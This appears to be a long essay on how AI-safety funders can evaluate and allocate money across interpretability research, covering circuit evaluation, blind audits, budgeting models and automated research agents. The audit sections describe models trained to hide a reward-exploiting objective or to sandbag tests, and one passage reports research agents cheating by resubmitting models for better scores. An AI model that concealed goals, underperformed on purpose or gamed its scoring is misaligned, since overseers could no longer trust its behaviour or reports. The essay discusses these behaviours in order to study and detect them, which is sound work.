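A grantee who expects this check can choose a safe result for it. Running the same code on the same data will also reproduce any mistake in the code. The funder should choose which result to check after the work is complete, and ask for a test on a model that the grantee didn't use. Bai and colleagues include such a test, in which their evaluator tries to apply a finding to new models and new data.

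### Whether explanations are right

Replication can't show that an explanation is correct. Researchers who claim to have found the circuit behind a behaviour usually disable the rest of the model and check whether the circuit still gives the same answers, a property they call faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of the same size and finds that the faithfulness score can favour the one that is worse at reproducing the intact model's behaviour. This happens because disabling the rest of the model changes the conditions in which the circuit works, so a circuit that is less affected by the change can score higher even if it is the poorer explanation. Faster methods of searching for circuits don't help if the score they maximise is higher for the wrong circuit.

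In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang (2026) found another way for a circuit to pass without explaining much. One standard task checks whether a model completes "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On tasks like this, many circuits closely reproduced a model's correct answers but missed most of its errors, and one reproduced only 14.2% of them. When Zhang restored some attention heads (parts that move information between words) that this circuit had left out, the figure rose to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point.

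This matters to a safety funder, which mostly wants explanations of failures. If a model answers correctly 95% of the time, a circuit can match 95% of its answers without explaining any of its mistakes. Grantees can also raise their scores, knowingly or not, by testing only prompts that the model gets right. A simple remedy is for the funder to ask for separate scores on correct and incorrect answers.

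### Use by others, baselines and release decisions

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability by the decisions it leads to outside the field. An insight counts if it leads someone to take an action "that would not have been taken otherwise", which is close to a counterfactual return. They also ask how precisely researchers specify the action and whether anyone has tested it. They don't want to hold all exploratory work to this standard. Even among papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

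Citations are a poor guide to such decisions. Orgad and colleagues cite earlier research showing that most citations of interpretability papers credit an idea rather than a change to how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model. Downloads of a tool are easy to count but also easy to inflate, because automated systems may download the same package every time they test other software. A funder would learn more by finding ten outside groups that used the tool and asking what they would have done without it. The funder should choose the groups, since a grantee would naturally suggest satisfied users.

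Gains over baselines are the most direct measure of whether a method adds anything, and AxBench showed how badly a popular method can do on this measure. Grantees can win the comparison by tuning their own method far more than the baseline. To prevent this, the funder could pay a second team to make the baseline as strong as possible, and reward that team if the baseline beats the grantee's method.

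Researchers can also fit a method to the test. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a largely favourable review of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, warns that the harder people optimise a proxy task, the further it may drift from the real goal. For example, in *Agentic-imodels* (2026), AI agents designed prediction models meant to be easy for other AI agents to understand, which the researchers measured with a set of questions about each model. Some designs scored well by including the answers in the model's text description. The researchers could detect this because they had kept 157 other questions for a final test.

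The measure closest to the purpose of safety funding is whether a company changes a decision about releasing a model. Interpretability is now part of some pre-release checks, such as Anthropic's use of steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and natural language autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6. But a company can run a tool, describe it in a safety report and release the model as planned, and the report would still make the tool look influential and the company look careful.

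A funder could ask a company to record its provisional decision before it sees the interpretability results, and its final decision afterwards. If the two never differ over ten releases, the tool has probably had little direct influence, although it might still have reassured people for good reasons. Companies do not have to agree to this, and grantees cannot control whether they do, so it would be unfair to judge a two-year university project by this measure alone.

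### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In the best-known example, from 2025, researchers gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its behaviour during training, then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated found it, according to *AuditBench*. This is better evidence than a demonstration in which the researchers already know the answer. But with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and the same teams could not repeat the exercise once they knew the objective.

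The game also included no harmless models, so a team that always reported a fault would have raised no false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added some. Auditors at the UK's AISI received five models. Two deliberately underperformed on tests of ability, and the other three were harmless but behaved oddly in ways that looked suspicious. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They had missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With a further 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

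Someone guessing at random would get one or none right 19% of the time, so this doesn't prove that the methods are useless. It does show how much a test's results can change when false accusations count. Several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, looked promising when the researchers tried them after learning the answers, but Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that the auditors could have won with them. A funder should therefore count only predictions that a grantee recorded before the answers came out.

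*AuditBench*, the main successor from 2026, replaces human auditors with an AI investigator, which can start afresh every time. It ran the investigator 16 times on each of its 56 models with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set. The models have only 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, so these runs provide far less evidence than 896 independent tests would, but still much more than four teams could. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second AI model write varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

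The results for interpretability tools depended on how the researchers had made the models. They trained each behaviour into a model with either documents describing it or example conversations, then used a weaker or stronger method to train the model not to confess. The table shows the average effect of five tools that read or change a model's internals, compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
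|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 points higher |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

A grantee who tested these tools only on models like those in the first row could honestly report that access to internals helps, while one who tested only on the harder models would conclude that it hinders the investigation. One reason it can hinder is that a noisy tool can distract the investigator from questions that would have worked. The funder should therefore choose the target models and include several kinds.

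*AuditBench* lets the investigator make ten guesses and counts a run as a success if any of them is right. An investigator could exploit this scoring rule by listing ten common faults, such as flattery and self-promotion, whatever the evidence showed. Including models with no faults to find and penalizing wrong guesses would discourage this. The *AuditBench* models are also public, so a funder that wants a fair test needs new ones.

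Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. *AuditBench* points out that narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas an accidental fault might be spread more widely. Companies could help by supplying faults they found and fixed themselves. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English prompt in Russian would make a good test, because the fault was accidental and Anthropic knows its cause.

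## Dividing a budget across research programs

A funder that has measured its past grants well still has to decide where the next ones should go. That depends on each program's marginal return, which is what the next dollar would add.

### The rule of equal marginal returns

A funder gets the most from a budget by giving each dollar to the program where it would add the most, given what everyone else already spends there. Each extra dollar usually adds less as a program grows, because the best groups already have grants and the few senior people can't supervise more students. The funder should therefore divide its budget so that the next dollar would add the same amount in every program it supports, and less in any program it leaves out.

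Suppose a program with total funding F produces value equal to a × ln(F), where ln is the natural logarithm and the weight a measures how promising the program is. Every doubling of F then adds the same value, and the marginal return is a/F. A foundation has $25 million to divide among three programs, with these invented figures:

| Program | Weight | Existing funding | Marginal return before | Foundation gives | Marginal return after |
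|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 5 | $60M | 0.083 | $0 | 0.083 |
| AI explainers | 3 | $10M | 0.300 | $14M | 0.125 |
| Training data | 2 | $5M | 0.400 | $11M | 0.125 |

With the foundation's money, the three programs would have $100 million. If the foundation could divide all of it, it would follow the weights and give $50 million to probes, $30 million to AI explainers and $20 million to training data. But probes already have $60 million, and the foundation can't take any of it back. It should give probes nothing more and divide the other $40 million in the ratio 3 to 2, which brings AI explainers to $24 million and training data to $16 million.

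The most promising program therefore gets nothing, and the foundation's money adds 4.95 units of value. Dividing the money according to the weights would add 4.01, and giving it all to probes would add 1.74. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's software follows the same rule by directing each small sum to the applicant that a recommender values most at that point.

The logarithm is least realistic for programs with almost no money. It makes their first dollars enormously valuable, so the rule would give something to every unfunded idea. But a group that needs two engineers and a computing cluster can do little with $200,000. A funder should estimate the smallest useful budget for each program and leave out any program that it can't bring up to that level.

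### Other funders and wrong estimates

The right division also depends on what other funders plan to do. If another foundation has decided to put $10 million into AI explainers, the best gifts in the example become $10 million for AI explainers and $15 million for training data.

Other funders may also react to the gift. Suppose that for every dollar the foundation gives to AI explainers, they withdraw 50 cents and spend it outside interpretability. The best gifts are again $10 million and $15 million, because half of what the foundation gives to AI explainers only replaces money they would have given. If they move the 50 cents to probes instead, that money still does some good, and the best gifts return to almost exactly $14 million and $11 million. A foundation should therefore ask the largest funders how they would respond and where any money they withdrew would go.

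The weights are harder to determine because nobody can measure how promising a program is. The next table shows how much of the possible gain the foundation would lose if its weights were wrong and it kept to its original plan.

| What is really true | Best gifts to probes, AI explainers and training data | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Probes have twice the weight | $6.7M, $10M, $8.3M | 3% |
| AI explainers and training data have each other's weights | $0, $6M, $19M | 7% |
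| Research on training data is worthless | $0, $25M, $0 | 30% |

Probes would warrant no funding until their weight reached 7.5, and even at 10 the mistake does little harm. Rough estimates are good enough for comparing programs that all work to some degree. Putting a lot of money into a method that doesn't work at all is a bigger mistake, and a small test can often prevent it.

### What a pilot is worth

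Suppose a $20 million program to build a new kind of lie detector has a 15% chance of producing $100 million of value. Its expected net value is 0.15 × $100 million − $20 million, or minus $5 million, so a funder should turn it down.

A $1 million pilot can make a research program worth trying, because the funder pays for the full program only after a good result. For example, the pilot might give a good result for 80% of programs that would succeed (its sensitivity) and for 10% of those that would fail (its false positive rate).

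- The chance that the program would succeed and the pilot goes well is 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12.
- The chance that the program would fail and the pilot goes well anyway is 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.085.
- The funder therefore pays the $20 million with a chance of 0.205.

The plan's expected value is 0.12 × $100 million − 0.205 × $20 million − $1 million, or $6.9 million. A good pilot result raises the chance of success from 15% to 59%, and a bad one lowers it to 4%. The pilot doesn't have to be very accurate. Even if it went well for half of the programs that would fail, the plan's expected value would still be slightly positive.

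The same pilot would be a waste of money for a program with a 60% chance of success. Even after a bad result, the chance would still be 25%, giving the program an expected value of $25 million against a cost of $20 million, so the funder should go ahead whatever the result. Before paying for a pilot, a funder should write down which result would make it drop the program. If no plausible result would, it should skip the pilot.

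In *Funding criteria for research, development, and exploration projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) treat this as a general feature of research. The funder can review a project at every stage, so its decision about the current stage should take into account the decisions it can make later. A project can be worth starting even when the funder shouldn't commit to finishing it. The Schmidt pilot follows this logic. However, Schmidt Sciences describes its progress meetings with grantees as "not evaluative", so it will need another way to decide whether the results justify a larger investment.

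Funders also have a reason to wait for another funder to pay for a pilot, because they can read the results for free. *Subsidizing Research Programs With Severe Information Constraints* (2017) analyses the same problem among competing companies. In its model, companies always free-ride on each other's research unless they form a consortium, receive unrestricted money or have to do a minimum amount of research. Interpretability funders could form a consortium fairly easily. If five of them would all use the results of a $1 million pilot, each could pay $200,000.

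### Starting many projects and stopping most

A funder can extend this idea by giving many groups a small amount of money and then continuing to fund only the best. *Fostering breakthrough technologies* (Vilkkumaa et al., 2015) models a funder that reviews projects partway through and can abandon some to free money for others. To get as many exceptional projects as possible, the funder should start many and abandon a high proportion, whereas to get the most total value, it should start fewer and fund them for longer. The two policies differ most when early judgements are very uncertain but improve soon after work begins.

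Interpretability seems to fit that description. AI safety researchers barely agree when they judge short proposals, but a few weeks of experiments can show whether a probe beats its baseline. To see why the timing of the review matters, suppose a funder has $10 million, each project costs $1 million to complete, and one in ten would be a breakthrough. Suppose also that reviews are as accurate as the pilot above.

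| Policy | Projects started | Projects completed | Expected breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete everything | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Review after spending half the money | 17 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Review after spending a tenth | 39 | 6.6 | 3.1 |

Completing every project also yields nine ordinary projects, compared with 3.5 under the earliest review. If ordinary projects are worth nearly as much as breakthroughs, the funder should stop fewer projects.

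*Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies* (Parkkali, 2024), a master's thesis that extends the model of Vilkkumaa and colleagues, found a much smaller benefit from abandoning projects halfway. In its main case, the correlation with a project's true value is about 0.4 for the first evaluation and about 0.86 for a review halfway through. A funder that completed every project it started got 1.01 excellent projects per funding period, with a 1% chance of missing a modest target for total value. Abandoning about a third of the projects halfway increased the number of excellent projects to 1.11, but also increased the chance of missing the target to 4%. Abandoning nearly half gave 1.14 excellent projects and a 13% chance of missing the target.

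The option to stop projects was worth at most about 10% in these results, and nothing to a very cautious funder. This is partly because the funder had already spent half the money before it learned anything, and partly because the model makes it abandon the same amount of work in every period, however good the current projects are. Evidence from companies is less direct but agrees with the models. Parkkali cites Klingebiel and Rammer's study of 1,500 German companies, which found that a broad selection of projects helped most when conditions were uncertain and companies could abandon some of them.

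Ricón objects on Nintil that funders don't choose from a fixed pool of projects, because researchers propose what they expect to get funded. If researchers think a funder will stop most projects early, they may never propose one that needs three years to show results, and the funder will be choosing among safe ideas. Manso's model of secure funding supports this, because a researcher who could lose everything after one failure does better with familiar methods.

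But a funder that promises not to stop projects also becomes more cautious about which ones it starts. *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) shows this for investors and entrepreneurs. An investor who tolerates early failure attracts people who want to experiment, but gives up the option to abandon a bad project. The most radical projects depend most on that option, so the investor turns them down. In the pilot example, a funder that had promised to finish whatever it started would have to pay $21 million for an expected $15 million, so it would never run the pilot. If all investors compete by promising tolerance, nobody may be left to fund the most radical projects.

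The model of Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also suggests a solution, because its results depend heavily on how badly failure hurts the entrepreneur. A funder can stop a project but keep paying the researcher. It might promise three years of salary and release the computing budget in stages, so that a researcher whose method fails loses a few months' work but not a job. Switching projects is cheaper in interpretability than in biology, where it can leave a laboratory with equipment and animals it no longer needs.

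### How long to wait for a result

An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's publication, reports that the best time to stop an unfinished project depends surprisingly little on its chance of success, as long as that chance is below about 50%. It depends more on how quickly new projects arrive and how quickly successes arrive. A funder with many good alternatives gives up more with each month it spends on a stalled project.

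The faster a sound method tends to produce results, the more a funder can learn from their absence. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of being sound, and a sound method has a 20% chance each month of producing a clear result. After six months without a clear result, the chance that the method is sound falls to 21%. If a sound method has only a 5% chance each month, the chance that the method is sound is still 42% after six months.

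Setting the same deadline for every interpretability program would be a mistake. If a probe still hasn't beaten its baseline after six months, funders have reason to worry. But six months without results is little evidence against a mathematical theory of how models develop during training, which might take years to make a testable prediction. The two-week check suggested by the DeepMind team suits open-ended experiments but would stop most theoretical work before it could succeed.

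### Spreading researchers across rival approaches

A program that is less likely to work can still deserve some researchers. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that each scientist may have good reason to prefer the most promising approach, but science as a whole does better if some of them work on rival approaches.

Suppose ten researchers want to detect deception. Approach A has a 60% chance of being right, approach B has a 30% chance, and there is a 10% chance that neither is right. Each researcher who works on the right approach has a 30% chance of making it succeed.

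| Working on A | Working on B | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58% |
| 8 | 2 | 72% |
| 6 | 4 | 76% |

If all ten researchers work on A because it is more likely to be right, the tenth adds less than 2 percentage points, while the first researcher on B would add 9.

Kitcher noticed that researchers' ambition can partly solve the problem. If the researchers on the successful approach share the credit equally, crowding makes an approach less attractive. In this example, nobody gains by switching once eight people work on A and two on B. This split achieves most of the possible improvement without any planning. A funder could pay two more people to work on B, but it should first check how many already do.

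Kitcher's argument works only if somebody knows, at least roughly, each approach's chance of success, and if the approaches can fail independently. Several interpretability methods rely on the idea that a model stores concepts as directions in its activity. Suppose there is a 60% chance that this is true of deception, and that four methods each have a 50% chance of working if it is true and no chance if it isn't. Each method then has a 30% chance overall, and the chance that at least one works is 56%. If a funder replaces one of them with an unrelated method that has only a 20% chance, the chance that at least one works rises to 62%.

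Reviewers who score proposals one at a time will usually miss the value of funding a method unrelated to the others, because that method would rank last. A funder could ask its reviewers to list the assumptions each proposal depends on, then consider the proposals together before choosing.

### Shifting money as results arrive

A funder can change the division over time. Statisticians study repeated choices like this as bandit problems, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide money between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better.

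One solution is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that gives each program a share of the budget equal to its chance of being the best one, judging by the results so far. Suppose six of ten grants for probes have produced a useful result, and so has one of two grants for circuit tracing. If the funder began with no opinion about either program, the chance that circuit tracing has the higher success rate is 38%, so it gets 38% of the next round. Its share is that large because two grants are weak evidence. If ten more circuit-tracing grants then produce four useful results, and there are no new results for probes, its share falls to 21%.

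This approach is better than the common habit of giving most of the money to whichever program did best last year, which can deprive a good program of funding after a little bad luck. But grants differ from slot machines in several ways. A grant may take two years to produce results, rather than paying out at once, and by then the funder may have made two more rounds of decisions. A research program's odds of success can also change, unlike a slot machine's, because better models become available or the program runs out of good problems. The simple version of the approach also counts every success equally and ignores diminishing marginal returns.

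A funder can use the idea without the full mathematics by reviewing the division once a year, giving less weight to results more than two years old, and keeping a minimum share for each program it still considers plausible. It should also judge results by tests chosen in advance, because otherwise each group will have an incentive to call its own results useful.

### The cost of moving researchers to new topics

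When a funder moves money between programs, researchers may not follow it. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the NIH offered grants for research on particular topics, and found that even a small change of direction required a substantial amount of money. According to an abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

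The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that scientists mostly applied to calls that were already close to their work. Being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money offered mattered much less. An interpretability funder that announces $14 million for AI explainers should therefore expect most applications to come from people who already study them or can describe their current work that way.

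Myers also estimated how productive the grants were and found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted ones, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted calls. The earlier version of the paper had concluded that the costs and benefits of targeted and open grants were quite similar.

Persuading researchers to switch programs probably takes less money in interpretability than in biomedicine. Someone who has spent two years on sparse autoencoders can train a probe on the same model in an afternoon, using much of the same software. Google DeepMind's team changed direction without being offered four times as much money. Bringing in an established neuroscientist or statistician would cost more, because they would have to learn a new literature and might lose standing in their old field. Doctoral students have the least to lose, so fellowships might build up a neglected program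 better than large grants to professors. The students would still need supervisors who know the program.

### When results might come too late

AI progress gives interpretability research deadlines that few other sciences face. A method that takes six years to develop is worth little if very powerful AI arrives in three, or if models change so much that the method no longer applies. Suppose the chance of either happening is 15% each year. To justify the same funding as a two-year program, a six-year program's results must then be worth about 1.9 times as much. If the annual chance is 5%, they need to be worth only 1.2 times as much. Funders who agree about the science can therefore rank the same programs differently if they disagree about how quickly AI will advance.

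Deadlines also make pilots less valuable, because pilots take time. If a pilot delays the lie-detector program by a year, and there is a 30% chance that the delay makes the program useless, the plan's value falls from $6.9 million to $3.3 million. The pilot is still worthwhile unless that chance exceeds about 57%. A funder in a hurry should keep its pilots but run several at once rather than one after another.

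### Salaries or computing

AI agents may change what a research budget should buy. The most detailed evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults, including deception and flattery, in small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 processor, received a score and tried again.

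Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

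Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a better score. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating.

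An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not including its processor, while Anthropic pays its human researchers $150 an hour. If each of five agents kept a processor, also at $4 an hour, for the full 48 hours, the agents would cost $960 and the processors another $960. The total of $1,920 would buy less than 13 hours of a human researcher's time.

With larger models, computing makes up most of the budget. Chen and colleagues also ran 12 agents for a week on a model with 72 billion weights. If each agent needed eight processors, the computing would cost about $64,500 and the agents about $8,100. The pattern is similar in other fields. In *MatHarness* (2026), an automated materials science project, using the AI models cost at most tens of dollars, while the simulations took hundreds of processor-hours or more.

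Human supervision can cost as much as computing. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week automated study of neural network design that used about 2,400 processor-hours, or $9,600 at $4 an hour. People also spent one to two hours a day watching for problems during active phases. If every weekday was active, their time would cost between $7,500 and $15,000 at Anthropic's rate of $150 an hour.

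Prices also vary widely between agents. *ASI-Bench* (2026) found that two systems with almost the same score on research tasks cost $684 and $2,728 per run. A funder comparing proposals for automated research should ask what each would achieve with the same total budget, including staff time. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that a system that beats its baseline by spending far more hasn't necessarily found a better method.

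These results apply less directly to interpretability, which rarely has an automatic test of success. The agents in the Anthropic study were training models to behave better, and such a test showed after each attempt whether they had succeeded. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that apparent agreement between an agent's explanations and those of human experts could hide deeper problems with the evaluation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reports that current mechanistic tools don't clearly help the agents that use them.

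Without an automatic test, people have to check the results by hand, which took Bai and colleagues an average of 2.2 hours per interpretability project. At that rate, checking 150 attempts would take 330 hours and cost $49,500, or about 26 times as much as producing them. Extra computing would only increase the number of unchecked results.

The split between salaries and computing should depend on the research program. In work on lie detectors, a funder can score thousands of attempts automatically, so it makes sense to spend more on AI agents and processors. The funder should also pay for hidden tests, because agents that try hundreds of methods will find any weakness in a public test. In work on circuits, where people still disagree about what a good explanation is, most of the money should still go to researchers.

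A program should not get a larger share of the budget just because its research becomes cheaper. In the logarithmic example, if every dollar spent on AI explainers bought twice as much research, the added value would be the same at any level of funding, so the best division would stay at $0, $14 million and $11 million. The division should change if automation removes the cause of diminishing returns. For instance, a program that had run out of supervisors could use much more money than before if agents need less supervision than students.

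Agents are also likely to become cheaper, which is a reason to delay some spending. *The second half of harness design* (2026) reports that the price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. It also warns that preparing data, checking results and correcting errors can still take weeks or months. A funder who expects to have several years could hold back some money for routine experiments and spend now on training people to judge explanations and on building models with known faults.
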